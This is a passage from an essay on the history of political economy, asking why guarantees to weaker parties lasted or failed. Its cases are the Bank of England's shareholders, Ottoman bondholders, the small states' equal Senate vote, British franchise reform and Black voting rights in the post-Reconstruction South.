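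Party loyalty does not easily explain that renewal. Stasavage's theory accounts well for how nervous investors were and how much interest they charged, but the Bank kept its charter under the party its shareholders feared. The Tories had inherited the deficits of a long war and needed the Bank's help to keep their short-term bills in circulation, which seems to have protected the Bank when its political allies could not.

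The test was short, however, because the Tories lost power in 1714–15 and the Whigs then governed for decades. *Partisan politics and public debt* (Stasavage 2007) dates the consolidation of Britain's financial revolution to 1715, not 1688. Twenty years of Tory government in peacetime would have put the Bank in much greater danger, and nobody knows how it would have fared.

### When the government could borrow elsewhere

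North and Weingast note that medieval rulers tended to rob one group of lenders once they had found a richer one. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews after Italian merchants began to operate on a larger scale. By that precedent, the Bank should have been at risk from the later eighteenth century, when the government raised a growing share of its long-term loans by selling annuities and bonds directly to the public.

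The Bank lost privileges as its loans became less important, but it kept its capital and its place at the centre of government finance. In 1833 the government paid off a quarter of its debt to the Bank and allowed large joint-stock banks to take deposits in London. Broz and Grossman suggest that it was willing to weaken the monopoly partly because it now had other sources of funds. By then the Bank managed the debt and the currency, and no other institution could easily have taken over. After 1855 the Bank had no guaranteed term, but Parliament did not dissolve it in the next ninety years, though it could have done so at any time on a year's notice.

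The shareholders' position was weaker than the Bank's because the state needed the institution and the people who ran it, but no longer needed the 17,000 investors who owned it. In 1945 a Labour government took office with a large majority and a commitment to nationalise the Bank. *A balancing act in public ownership* (Hewitt, 2026) traces the policy to 1931, when the previous Labour government fell and Britain abandoned the gold standard, which the Bank's governor had advised it to restore.

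The *Bank of England Act 1946* transferred all of the Bank's stock to the Treasury. For every £100 of Bank stock, shareholders received £400 of government stock paying 3 percent (Bank of England 2020), which gave them the same £12 a year the Bank had been paying. The Treasury then took a fixed dividend of £1,746,000 a year from the Bank, about 12 percent of its capital, which covered the interest on the compensation.

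This treatment was fair but did not fully protect shareholders. Anson and Capie calculate that the Bank had distributed only 37 percent of its profits between 1891 and 1946, and compensation that matched the dividend gave shareholders nothing specific for the rest. Shareholders also exchanged a share in a business for an income fixed in pounds. By the time the government repaid the stock in May 2015, inflation had destroyed most of the value of £12 a year, though anyone who had sold early avoided most of that loss.

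In 1946 the shareholders had almost nothing left to threaten the government with, and no law obliged Parliament to pay them anything. They were probably safe because the government still needed other lenders, so the case doesn't clearly show that a guarantee can survive without leverage. The government had a huge war debt to manage and seven more major nationalisations to come. Cheating the Bank's owners would have saved it less than £2 million a year and alarmed the investors it still had to borrow from.

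The people who ran the Bank did rather better than its owners. According to Hewitt, the governor, Lord Catto, had worked closely with Treasury officials during the war and persuaded ministers to drop a clause that would have let the Bank dictate what assets other banks held. The Treasury gained the power to give the Bank directions in the public interest, but it must consult the governor first and has never used the power.

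### Foreign creditors in Constantinople

Creditors of the Ottoman Empire obtained much more direct control. The empire had borrowed heavily in London and Paris since the Crimean War, and it defaulted in 1875–76. In December 1881, after a ruinous war with Russia, the sultan's government reached a settlement with its bondholders, who agreed to cut its debt to them by roughly half. In exchange, the government handed over the revenues from salt, tobacco, stamps, spirits, fishing and silk to the new Ottoman Public Debt Administration, run by a council made up mostly of foreign bondholders' representatives.

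Unlike the Bank of England's owners, who had relied on English officials to collect the duties and hand over the money, the Ottoman bondholders employed their own tax collectors, who eventually outnumbered the staff of the empire's finance ministry. This was safer for creditors who distrusted the government, and it helped the empire borrow again at lower rates. But the bondholders' council could keep collecting only because an Ottoman government that expelled it would have faced Britain, France and the other European powers whose citizens held the bonds.

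That protection failed when the powers went to war with one another. The empire joined the First World War on Germany's side in 1914, and payments to British and French bondholders stopped. The victors might have restored foreign control, but Turkish nationalists defeated the attempt to partition the country. The 1923 Treaty of Lausanne divided the old debt among the empire's successor states, and the Administration lost its power to collect taxes in Turkey.

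The creditors still recovered part of what the empire had borrowed. Turkey agreed to a repayment schedule in 1928, suspended it during the Depression, negotiated a large reduction in 1933 and made its last payment in 1954. Foreign collectors no longer operated on its territory, and the creditors had to accept terms that Turkey was willing to keep.

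## Small American states and the equal vote in the Senate

Parliament could repeal any rule that protected the Bank of England's shareholders, but in 1787 the small American states got a rule that was close to unrepealable. Each state elects two senators whatever its population, and Article V, which sets out how to amend the Constitution, forbids any amendment that would take away a state's equal vote in the Senate "without its Consent".

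### What the small states could refuse

Before 1787 the thirteen states belonged to a loose confederation. Each had one vote in its Congress, the legal scholar Robert Natelson explains in the Heritage Foundation's *Prohibition on Amendment* (2025). Congress and all thirteen state legislatures had to agree to any change in the Articles of Confederation, its founding agreement. Proposals to let Congress tax imports failed under this rule, according to *Article V* (2022) in the official commentary Constitution Annotated. Charles Pinckney of South Carolina complained that eleven or twelve states had supported some of the failed measures. A single small state could therefore stop the others from creating a national government able to pay its debts.

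As delegates were gathering in Philadelphia in May 1787, several Pennsylvanians, including Gouverneur Morris, wanted the large states to refuse the small ones an equal vote in the Convention. James Madison of Virginia, who took notes throughout the Convention, described this in an account now in the Quill Project, an online archive of constitutional negotiations. The idea failed, and each state had one vote. The credentials of Delaware's delegates, also in the archive, forbade them to change the states' equal vote.

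The small states could also walk out, though it was unclear who would suffer more if they did. In a speech reprinted by the University of Chicago Press, Madison asked whether they would be safer among larger neighbours with no common government, and whether those neighbours would offer them an equal vote in a new confederacy. Luther Martin of Maryland disagreed in another speech in the same collection, arguing that the large states were weak for their size and would threaten the small ones only if they had more votes. Gunning Bedford of Delaware went further on 30 June, according to Madison's notes in Teaching American History's *CC Day 32*, warning that if the large states dissolved the confederation, the small ones would "find some foreign ally" with more honour and good faith.

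### Five states to four

The large states wanted representation by population in both houses of the new legislature. On 30 June, James Wilson of Pennsylvania calculated that if each state had an equal vote, seven states with about 27 percent of Americans could outvote the other six. Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut replied that the few needed a check against the many, and that the large states would be secure because they would control the other house.

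Rufus King of Massachusetts suggested written guarantees of the states' rights instead of an equal vote. He said that the treaty uniting Scotland with England had reserved certain rights to the Scots, and that the English had not violated it. He expected the small states to call this "a mere paper security", but answered that if a fundamental agreement could not restrain physical power, they would be no safer without one. But King's guarantees would have needed someone else to enforce them, and the small states wanted votes they could use themselves.

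The size of a proportional Senate was also a problem. *Creation of the Senate* (Schulz, 1937) records King's estimate that it would need 80 to 100 members before Delaware was entitled to one. Wilson offered a senator for every 100,000 people and at least one for each state, as a temporary concession. Benjamin Franklin suggested equal votes on questions of state sovereignty and, on money questions, votes in proportion to each state's tax payments. Neither proposal won over the small states.

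On 2 July the states tied five to five on equal votes in the Senate, with Georgia's delegates divided, according to Teaching American History's *Monday, July 2*. George Washington told Alexander Hamilton that he almost despaired of an agreement, the Congressional Research Service (2008) reports. After the tie, a committee proposed representation by population in the House and equal votes in the Senate. The Quill Project's *Records of the Federal Convention* shows that the committee offered the two only as a package.

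The package passed on 16 July by five states to four, with Massachusetts divided and three states absent. The Convention was still close to breaking up, as Madison's account in Teaching American History's *Monday, July 16* shows. Edmund Randolph of Virginia suggested adjourning so that the large states could consider what to do. William Paterson of New Jersey said he would gladly second a motion to adjourn for good, and Randolph explained that he had meant only until the next day.

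Members from the large states met the following morning. Some were ready to propose a separate constitution without the small states, but others thought a union was worth accepting equal votes. Several delegates from small states also attended and could see that the large states would not act together. The small states had a narrow majority in the Convention, but it probably helped them more that they seemed readier to leave without an agreement.

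### A condition added two days before the signing

The compromise gave the small states an equal vote in the Senate but did not stop a later amendment from taking it away. The Convention first limited the amendment power to protect the slave states. On 10 September John Rutledge of South Carolina said he could not accept a procedure that would let states without slavery change the clauses protecting it (Linder, *What in the Constitution Cannot Be Amended?*, 1981). The delegates agreed to forbid any amendment before 1808 that affected the import of slaves or the rule for direct taxes.

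Five days later Roger Sherman of Connecticut asked for similar protection. He feared that three-quarters of the states might abolish a particular state or take away its equality in the Senate. According to Teaching American History's *CC Day 88*, Sherman first tried to delete the three-quarters figure and let future conventions decide how many states had to agree. He then proposed that no amendment could, without a state's consent, interfere with its "internal police" (its control of its own affairs) or its equal vote in the Senate. Madison objected that every state would soon want a special exemption, and the motion lost eight states to three. Sherman next moved to strike out Article V entirely, and that motion lost eight to two.

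Gouverneur Morris, who had begun the summer by trying to deny the small states an equal vote in the Convention, then proposed to protect only their equal vote in the Senate. Sherman had also asked to protect each state's control over its internal affairs, and he got nothing until Morris dropped that request. The delegates accepted Morris's motion without debate, and Madison attributed the motion to the "circulating murmurs of the small States". The large states had already conceded equal votes in July, and a new dispute two days before the end of the Convention might have cost them signatures.

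### How consent differs from a supermajority

Congress can change an ordinary law with a majority in each house and the president's signature. An amendment normally needs two-thirds of each house and then three-quarters of the states, which meant 10 of 13 in 1787 and 38 of 50 today. Reformers who need three-quarters can do without 3 states of the 13, or 12 of the 50, and will naturally leave out those that object most. Sherman was afraid that Connecticut would be among them. If every state that would lose must consent, reformers cannot leave any of them out.

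Ralph Rossum, who wrote an earlier version of the Heritage Foundation's *Prohibition on Amendment*, contrasts this condition with the one Rutledge obtained. The protection for the equal vote never expires, but a state can give it up, whereas nobody could waive the protection for importing slaves, which expired after twenty years. Natelson points out that the states could have one, three or ten senators each, as long as they all had the same number.

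In principle, the large states could buy the small states' consent. Suppose the large states would gain 100 from seats in proportion to population, and each of twenty small states would lose 2. The large states could pay each small state 3 and still come out 40 ahead. But every small state would know that its refusal alone could stop the reform. If each held out for 6, the total would be 120, more than the large states would gain, and there would be no deal. Under an ordinary three-quarters rule, the large states could leave out the twelve small states that demanded the most and pay only eight. A small state would also be wise to demand payment in advance, because it would have less power to collect after giving up its votes.

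### Could the states repeal the condition first?

Article V says that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, but it does not expressly protect this rule from amendment. Three-quarters of the states might therefore repeal the rule, which would not in itself take a senator from any state, and then redistribute the seats with a second amendment. George Mader, a law professor cited in Constitution Annotated, says lawyers generally accept that amending rules can be used to amend themselves.

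The Constitution Annotated nevertheless rejects the two-step method, because a state would still lose its equal vote without agreeing to it. Linder takes a similar view of a later attempt to protect slavery from constitutional amendment, arguing that only a "hidebound formalist" would think it mattered whether opponents used one amendment or two. This seems the better reading, since a protection that three-quarters of the states could remove in two votes would add very little to the ordinary amendment rule.

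The courts have never had to decide whether the equal vote is beyond amendment. The Supreme Court called it a "permanent and unalterable" exception to the power of amendment in 1855, but in a case about something else. Scholars also disagree about which clauses are beyond amendment. According to Legal History Blog's *Mader on Constitutional Unamendability* (2016), Mader counts two in the original Constitution: the slave-trade protection and the ban on religious tests for office. He leaves out the equal vote, presumably because a state can consent to losing it.

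The puzzle has had little practical importance because even the first step would need approval from 38 states. Orts (2019), in *Senate Democracy*, calculates that thirteen state legislatures representing less than 5 percent of Americans could block any amendment. The supermajority requirement has protected the small states, and nobody knows how much protection the consent condition would add if 38 states wanted to change the Senate.

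A large enough majority could also abandon the Constitution and write another. The delegates of 1787 had done much the same to the Articles of Confederation. The Articles required all thirteen states to agree to any change, but the Convention let its Constitution take effect among the first nine to ratify. Rhode Island, which had sent no delegates, therefore could not use its veto under the Articles to stop the other states from forming a new government without it. It stayed out until May 1790, when the Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with it, and ratified within two weeks.

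### The population gap since 1790

The first census, in 1790, counted 747,610 people in Virginia and 59,096 in Delaware (Teaching American History, *All Numbers are as Reported in the 1790 Census*), a ratio of 12.7 to 1. Excluding enslaved people, the ratio was about 9 to 1. In the latest census, in 2020, California was the most populous state, with 39,538,223 people, and Wyoming the least, with 576,851 (Census Bureau 2021), a ratio of 68.5 to 1.

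The large states now have more to gain from changing the equal-vote rule. Orts estimates that in 1790 the smallest states could form a Senate majority with about 30 percent of the population, and that by 2019 they needed less than 20 percent. The senators who confirmed Brett Kavanaugh to the Supreme Court in 2018 represented 44 percent of Americans.

Delaware and Wyoming still have two senators each, even though the small states have lost the leverage they had in Philadelphia. They lost their veto when the Constitution replaced the Articles of Confederation, and the Civil War ended any realistic threat to leave. In 1869 the Supreme Court described the country as "an indestructible Union, composed of indestructible States".

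Reformers have mostly looked for ways around the rule. In 1978 Congress proposed an amendment to treat the District of Columbia as a state for representation, which would have given it two senators. Opponents argued that seating senators from a place that was not a state would deprive the states of their equal vote, so all fifty states would have to agree. Only sixteen had ratified the amendment when it expired in 1985, and the courts never had to rule on the argument.

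Orts proposes that Congress redistribute Senate seats by ordinary law, with at least one for each state. He argues that later amendments protecting the right to vote give Congress the power to override the older guarantee of an equal vote for each state. Even if he is right, the bill would have to pass the Senate, where many members would be voting to reduce their own state's representation. He also lists a proposal by the former congressman John Dingell to abolish the Senate, and one by the law professor Burt Neuborne to divide large states such as California into two or three. Dividing a state would respect the equal vote but require approval from Congress and that state's legislature.

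The guarantee is probably weakest against a change in the Senate's powers, because each state could keep an equal vote in a chamber that no longer decided anything. Natelson treats it as an open question whether an amendment could move those powers elsewhere or abolish the Senate, and compares this with Britain's transfer of powers away from the House of Lords. Linder thinks such an amendment should be valid unless its purpose was to weaken the small states. Judges have also refused to extend the guarantee to other subjects. Opponents of the Fifteenth Amendment, which banned racial discrimination in voting, argued that it violated Article V by changing a state's electorate without its consent, but they lost, as did opponents of votes for women.

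### Why the equal vote lasted

Small states can use their equal vote in the Senate to protect that equality. A third of the senators, who in 2019 could have represented less than 8 percent of the population, can stop Congress from proposing an amendment. The barons of 1215 needed an army to enforce their charter, whereas senators from Wyoming can defend the rule by voting no. Their votes carry the same weight even though Wyoming is growing more slowly than Texas.

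The number of states that benefited from the equal vote also grew. In July 1787 Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts warned that new western states would abuse any power they acquired, as Teaching American History's *Saturday, July 14* records. The Convention narrowly rejected his attempt to limit their representation. Many of the 37 states that joined later had few people, and their senators had the same reason as Delaware's to keep the rule. In the 2020 census, 33 of the 50 states had fewer people than the average state. Most states therefore gain from the equal vote, even if a majority of Americans may lose by it, as *The Senate*, a 1997 law article, argues.

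The large states rely on the same Constitution for their seats in the House, free trade with other states and protection from federal interference. If a national majority ignored Wyoming's right to an equal vote in the Senate, those protections would become less secure too. That risk may well deter a breach, but its effect is hard to measure because the large states have never come close to attempting one.

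The large states have seldom had a common purpose. In 1787 Madison argued that slavery, which divided the northern and southern states, mattered much more than a state's size. Wilson thought the large states were more likely to be rivals than allies. Both men were largely right. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2020s, the two most populous states were usually on opposite sides in the Senate, since California elected Democrats and Texas elected Republicans. Texas Republicans had little reason to take seats from small Republican states and give some of them to California. The large states therefore had a weaker motive for breaking the promise of an equal vote than a population ratio of 68.5 to 1 suggests, and the survival of the equal vote is weaker evidence for entrenchment than it first appears.

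### What happened to the protections for slavery

The slaveholding states also won guarantees at the Convention. Before 1808, Congress could not ban the import of slaves or tax it at more than ten dollars a person, and no amendment could change this. The protection held for the full twenty years. Congress passed a ban in March 1807 that took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed.

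South Carolina and Georgia may have found an expiry date easier to accept because they expected to become more powerful. Bedford had complained on 30 June that both were voting with the large states in the hope of becoming large themselves. Delaware could not expect similar growth, so a twenty-year guarantee would have been of little use to it.

The fugitive slave clause, which required states to hand back people who had escaped from slavery elsewhere, had no expiry date. On 15 September the delegates removed "legally" from its description of those held to service, because some thought the word implied that slavery was morally legitimate. Article V gave the clause no special protection, but by 1860 it hardly needed any, because the fifteen slave states could together block an amendment until the Union had sixty states.

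The slave states could block repeal of the Fugitive Slave Clause, but it still worked badly because they could not make others carry it out. Enforcement required help from northern officials and citizens, many of whom refused, and several northern states passed laws to obstruct slave catchers. Delaware's equal vote in the Senate was safer partly because other states only had to count it.

Early in 1861, after seven slave states had decided to secede, Congress offered the South a stronger guarantee. The proposed Corwin Amendment would have barred any future amendment that let Congress interfere with slavery within a state. Linder reports that Senator Stephen Douglas of Illinois said it would be as sacred as the clause protecting each state's two senators. James Mason of Virginia agreed, but said it would be no more sacred than that, because the states that made a constitution could unmake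 it. Only a few states approved the amendment before the war made it irrelevant.

Secession also removed the slave states' best defence, their votes in Congress. With those votes they could have stopped Congress from proposing the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery and left the fugitive slave clause without effect. The amendment still needed approval from three-quarters of the states. It reached that number in December 1865 with the help of eight defeated southern states, whose new governments ratified it under pressure from Washington.

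That same month, Congress refused to seat the senators those states had elected. Most former Confederate states had no vote in the Senate until 1868 or later, and to regain their seats they had to ratify another amendment, the Fourteenth, which made former slaves citizens. Article V promised them an equal vote unless they consented to lose it, but they had just lost a war and could not make Congress honour the promise.

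## The threat of revolt and the right to vote: Britain and the American South

The small American states could already vote in the Convention when they bargained over the Senate, but most people in early nineteenth-century Britain had no vote. Much of their leverage over the government came from disorder, which, like the barons' army of 1215, could not last.

### Payments that stop when the danger passes

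Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, ask why a rich elite would share the vote with a poor majority that will use it to tax the rich. In their model, when the poor can threaten a revolution only occasionally, the elite cannot keep power by paying them to stay calm, even though payments look cheaper than sharing the vote.

At the start of each year, everyone learns whether the poor are able to revolt. The rich then either extend the vote or keep power and set the tax rate themselves. After seeing the offer, the poor decide whether to revolt. If the rich keep power, they have no reason to redistribute in years when the poor cannot revolt. The vote lets the poor set taxes in those years too, which turns their temporary de facto power into lasting de jure power.

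Suppose 80 poor people each earn 10 a year and 20 rich people each earn 110. The government can tax income at up to 50 percent, because a higher rate would drive everyone into work it cannot tax, and it divides the revenue equally among everyone. At the top rate, a poor person ends up with 20 and a rich person with 70. A revolution would destroy 60 percent of the economy and leave the rich with nothing, but each poor person would get 15 a year from what remained. With a discount factor of 0.9, an income of 1 a year is worth 10 today.

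Now suppose the poor can revolt in one year out of fifty, on average, and this is one of those years. If the rich keep power and pay only when threatened, a poor person can expect the usual 10 a year, worth 100, plus a payment of 10 now and a chance of later payments worth about 2. The total is about 112, which is not enough to prevent a revolution worth 150. The vote is worth 200 to a poor person, and the rich would rather have 70 a year than nothing, so they grant it.

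Write y for a poor person's income without redistribution, T for the most that taxes can add to it, r for their yearly income after a revolution, q for the chance that they can revolt in any given year, and δ for the discount factor. The rich need to extend the vote, and doing so keeps the peace, when

y + T(1 − δ(1 − q)) < r < y + T

The left side is the yearly value of payments that come only under threat, and the right side is the yearly value of the vote. In the example, the three numbers are 11.2, 15 and 20.

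People who can threaten revolt often are less likely to get the vote than people who rarely can. If the threat returned every other year, occasional payments would be worth 155 in total, and the rich could prevent a revolt without giving up power. Acemoglu and Robinson use this reasoning to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party in the late nineteenth century, got a welfare state while its rulers kept real power away from the elected parliament.

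The poor might also punish a broken promise by revolting at the next opportunity. *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of lecture slides (Acemoglu 2026), shows that this threat makes some payments in calm years credible. In the example, the rich would pay each poor person about 4 in a calm year, which raises the value of their promises to 148, still just short of 150. If the poor could revolt every twenty years, the rich would pay more than 8 and could keep the vote to themselves.

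Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) corrected the original result in a paper with the same main title. People who expect to gain the right to vote in the next crisis may tolerate a refusal in this one. The version on Acemoglu's slides therefore has a middle range in which the rich sometimes concede, sometimes risk refusing, and occasionally lose everything.

A more important assumption is that nobody can take the vote away again. Acemoglu and Robinson defend it by arguing that excluding people becomes harder once political parties have formed. But in their own account of France, the revolution of 1848 gave all men the vote, and within two years new restrictions had taken it away from 2.8 million of them.

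### Britain in 1832

At most 3 percent of the English population could vote before 1832. Some boroughs with a handful of voters elected two members of Parliament, while Manchester elected none. The Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830, and farm labourers burned haystacks and smashed threshing machines across much of southern and eastern England. The Whigs, who favoured limited reform, took office that November, and in March 1831 their reform bill survived a Commons vote by 302 to 301. They called an election and won it easily. The House of Lords rejected the bill that autumn, and more riots followed. The Lords gave way in 1832, when the king promised to create enough new peers to pass the bill.

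Acemoglu and Robinson quote the prime minister, Earl Grey, as saying he was reforming to prevent a revolution, but Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misinterpret him. The later reforms support their argument better. In the quiet 1850s Lord John Russell proposed giving better-off workers the vote, and the Commons saw no need for it. After a recession and riots in London's Hyde Park in 1866, Parliament passed a more generous measure, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million and gave workers a majority in every urban constituency. A third Act doubled the electorate in 1884.

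The 1832 Act fits the model badly. In the model, giving the vote to a few of the poor achieves nothing, because they still couldn't set taxes. The Act extended the vote mainly to middle-class householders and better-off tenants. The labourers who had rioted got nothing from it, and the Whig government had used troops against them. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, suggest that existing voters may have hoped a limited reform would cut the rioters off from radical leaders. This would explain a concession to potential allies of the poor, but the reform gave the poor themselves no guarantee.

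### Did the riots change votes?

Nearly all the Swing riots happened between the general elections of 1830 and 1831, and the second election was effectively a referendum on reform. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. They compared these counts with the share of each constituency's seats that reformers won in 1831, allowing for how the constituency had voted in 1826, how far a patron controlled it and what its people did for a living.

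Each additional riot nearby was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the reformers' share, with a standard error of about 0.18. Reformers' average share rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831. By Aidt and Franck's own figures, the riots account for 5.2 of those 13.7 points, or 38 percent, although they credit the riots with about half. That would be about 25 of England's 489 seats, and the reformers would probably have won the election without those seats.

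The riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which was held before most of them, and riots more than 50 kilometres away had no detectable effect. So the rioters probably did not just happen to live near voters who already wanted reform.

Aidt and Franck also used each constituency's travelling distance from Sevenoaks, the village where the riots began, to isolate the part of the riots' spread that was unrelated to local politics. These estimates, and others that match similar constituencies, are two to five times as large and could explain the reformers' entire gain. Saiegh argues in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization* that the distance-based estimates are larger because they ignore how unevenly the riots affected different places. The smaller estimate is safer and still shows that nearby violence moved some voters towards reform. It doesn't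 show that they feared revolution, since some may have decided that a Tory government had neglected the countryside.

Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen looked for the same pattern across Europe between 1820 and 1938. According to Acemoglu's slides, they related the share of adults who could vote in each country and year to the previous year's share and to a measure of revolutionary threat, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all of them at once. Because unrest at home may have the same causes as reform, they relied on upheavals in neighbouring countries, giving more weight to the nearer ones. They found that such threats led to wider voting rights. *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, by Aidt, Leon and colleagues, repeats this conclusion and adds evidence from Africa.

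A revolution in a neighboring country can spread democratic ideas as well as fear, and this method cannot easily distinguish the two effects. But the spread of ideas would not easily explain why reform so often came only in a crisis. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences finds strong evidence that democratic reforms tend to follow temporary economic downturns, which is consistent with reform being a response to a temporary threat of revolt.

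### Sewers and favours

Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, doubt that the British elite extended the vote only because they feared revolt. They argue that many existing voters were worse off under a small electorate, because politicians spent public money on favours for the few whose votes they might gain.

Suppose there are 100 voters and a budget of 100. Sixty voters always support the same party, and the other 40 will switch for a better offer. Dividing the budget among those 40 gives them 2.5 each, while spending it on sewers would be worth 1.5 to everybody. Candidates therefore offer favours to the 40, and the 60 loyal voters get nothing. If another 100 people with the same habits gain the vote, the budget has to be divided among 80 switchers. Each would get only 1.25, so they prefer the sewers. The original 60 loyal voters, a majority of the old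 electorate, then gain 1.5 each, so they have reason to support extending the vote even if nobody outside the electorate has any power.

British cities badly needed sewers. Life expectancy in the large provincial cities was about 29 years in the 1830s, and cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831–32. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17 percent in 1790 to 41 percent in 1890, and much of the increase paid for drains, clean water and paved roads. Poor relief meanwhile fell from 2 percent of national income in 1820 to less than 1 percent for most of the rest of the century. If the elite extended the vote as a promise to redistribute income, the redistribution came slowly. Acemoglu and Robinson point to the years after 1867, when Parliament made schooling free and, between 1906 and 1914, introduced pensions and health and unemployment insurance.

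Lizzeri and Persico present their theory as a complement to explanations based on the threat of revolution, and both seem necessary to account for the British case. Unrest helps explain when Parliament extended the vote, but few existing voters tried to reverse the extension partly because they benefited from it. If much of the elite gains from a wider vote, it has little reason to break the promise.

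The vote also survived the decline of the threat. In April 1848 the Chartists, a mass movement for votes for all men, held a great demonstration in London that came to nothing. Parliament made no major extension of the vote for another nineteen years, but it did not take back the votes it had granted in 1832, although an ordinary Act would have been enough. By then the legal right to take part had also given the new constituencies some de facto power. Aidt and Leon-Ablan's *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?* finds that places that gained representation in 1832 sent Parliament more petitions afterwards, partly because local groups became better organised.

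### How landowners can offset the vote

De facto power can also work against new voters. *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) models a few landowners who profit from keeping farm wages low and many workers who prefer a free labour market. Each year the two sides compete for control. The landowners can buy influence through lobbying, bribery or armed gangs, while the workers' strength comes from their numbers, luck and, in a democracy, the vote.

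Suppose there are ten landowners, a unit of money buys a unit of power, and each landowner spends 5 before the workers can vote. The vote then gives the workers an extra 20 units of power. Each landowner responds by spending 7, which raises their total from 50 to 70, and the workers' chance of winning stays the same. In symbols, each landowner spends an extra η/(φM), where η is the workers' advantage from the vote, φ is the power that a unit of money buys, and M is the number of landowners.

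The landowners restore the old odds because each keeps spending until another unit of money would bring in less than it costs. The return depends on the profit from cheap labour and on how close the contest is. The vote changes neither the profit nor the price of influence, so the landowners stop at the same odds as before. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance. The country has become a democracy, but wages are no more likely to rise, and the landowners have had to pay more to hold them down.

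Invariance is an extreme case. If democracy makes bribes and violence less effective, the landowners offset only part of the workers' gain. If the vote gives the workers a large enough advantage, the landowners may stop competing, and democracy becomes permanent. In another version of the model, the landowners find it harder to abolish democracy than to control the labour laws. This can produce what Acemoglu and Robinson call a captured democracy, in which elections continue for decades while the landowners choose the policies that matter most to them. Labour repression can even be more likely than without democracy.

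### The Fifteenth Amendment in Louisiana

In 1867, two years after the end of the Civil War, Congress placed ten southern states under military command, and the army oversaw the registration of Black men as voters. The governing Republicans needed their votes. Ulysses Grant, the Republican presidential candidate, won the popular vote in 1868 by about 300,000, with perhaps half a million Black votes. The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, entrenched Black men's right to vote by forbidding the federal and state governments to deny it because of race, colour or previous enslavement.

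Most former slaves still worked on other people's land. President Andrew Johnson had blocked plans to give freed families 40 acres each, and the planters kept their estates. Acemoglu and Robinson cite a study of five Alabama counties in which 101 of the 236 richest planter families of 1850 were still in the elite in 1870. The number had already fallen to 110 during the 1850s, before the war and emancipation. Alabama's planters obtained laws against vagrancy and against luring workers away from their employers, and they used the Ku Klux Klan to frighten labourers into staying.

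After a disputed election, President Rutherford Hayes came to terms with southern politicians and in 1877 withdrew the soldiers protecting the last Republican governments in the South. Many Black men continued to vote in the 1880s despite violence and fraud, but the region was close to a captured democracy because planters and their allies controlled most of what the state governments did.

Mississippi adopted a new constitution in 1890 that made voters pay a poll tax and satisfy a local official that they could read or understand a passage from it. Neither rule mentioned race, so neither openly contradicted the Fifteenth Amendment. Most other southern states adopted similar rules by 1908. Louisiana's constitution of 1898 required voters to pass a literacy test or own property, but exempted men whose fathers or grandfathers had been able to vote before 1867, when almost no Black man in the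 state could. Louisiana had 130,334 registered Black voters in 1896, 5,320 in 1900 and 1,342 in 1904.

The federal government could have stopped this, but it had lost interest. A bill to supervise federal elections died in the Senate in 1891, and in 1894 Congress repealed most of the laws that enforced the Fifteenth Amendment. The Supreme Court upheld Mississippi's rules in 1898. In 1903 it refused to order Alabama officials to register Jackson Giles, a Black man. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "a name on a piece of paper" would not defeat white Alabamians if they were determined to keep Black people from voting.

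Under the Fourteenth Amendment, a state that denied adult men the vote, as the southern states were doing, was to lose seats in the House of Representatives in proportion. Congress could have imposed this penalty without an army, but it never did. White southerners instead gained seats from the Black residents they kept from voting, because the census now counted those residents in full when Congress distributed House seats, where it had once counted only three-fifths of the enslaved.

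The Republicans had also found other supporters. Six western states joined the Union in 1889 and 1890 and sent mostly Republican senators to Washington, and in 1896 William McKinley won the presidency without carrying any former Confederate state. Black southerners had lost the army's protection in 1877, and by the end of the century the party that had promised them the vote no longer needed their votes.

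### Who gained from taking the vote away

Britain's reforms lasted even though an ordinary majority in Parliament could have repealed them. The Fifteenth Amendment was far harder to repeal, but it did almost nothing for Black southerners for two generations. Entrenchment protected the amendment's wording, but its effect, like that of the fugitive slave clause, depended on local officials. For the amendment to work, they had to register voters, keep the polls safe and count votes honestly.

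British workers could defend the vote themselves. After 1867 they outnumbered other voters in the towns, and both parties had to compete for them. Trade unions gained legal recognition, and from 1872 the secret ballot made it harder for employers and landlords to punish people for how they voted. Most Black southerners, by contrast, lived in states where they were a minority, and their landlords often had influence over the courts and the police. A Mississippi sharecropper told a federal official in 1936 that the landlord was the politician, the judge and the sheriff.

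The planters also had more to gain from breaking the promise. British manufacturers could tolerate workers voting, and the bargain gave them healthier cities. Plantation owners depended on cheap labour, and workers with political power could have ended the laws that kept it cheap. Acemoglu draws a similar conclusion in his slides from a version of the first model in which the elite can use force. In that version, the rich have more to lose from democracy when society is more unequal, so they are more willing to pay for repression.

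This explanation leaves out a good deal. Most white southerners owned no plantation, and the poll tax and literacy tests took the vote from many poor white men too. The model also assumes that landowners care only about rent, but many white southerners supported white supremacy for its own sake. It does explain why abolishing slavery and granting the vote changed the plantation economy so little while the same families owned the land.

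A weaker party is also not always safe just because the stronger party needs it. Southern planters depended heavily on Black workers, which gave the planters a reason to keep those workers from voting, moving or going to school.

### What changed by 1965

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the system weakened when the planters' need for labour fell. Mechanical cotton pickers arrived in 1949 and by the end of the 1950s were harvesting half the crop in the main cotton states. Large numbers of Black southerners had moved north, where they could vote and presidential candidates wanted their support. From 1960, the civil rights movement's sit-ins and other protests made the old order much harder to maintain.

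The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended literacy tests in the places with the worst records and allowed the federal government to send officials to register voters. It also required those places to get federal approval before changing any voting rule. This addressed a tactic southern states had used after 1890, replacing one discriminatory rule with another faster than anyone could challenge them. In Louisiana, about 32 percent of voting-age Black residents were registered before the Act and 59 percent by 1967.

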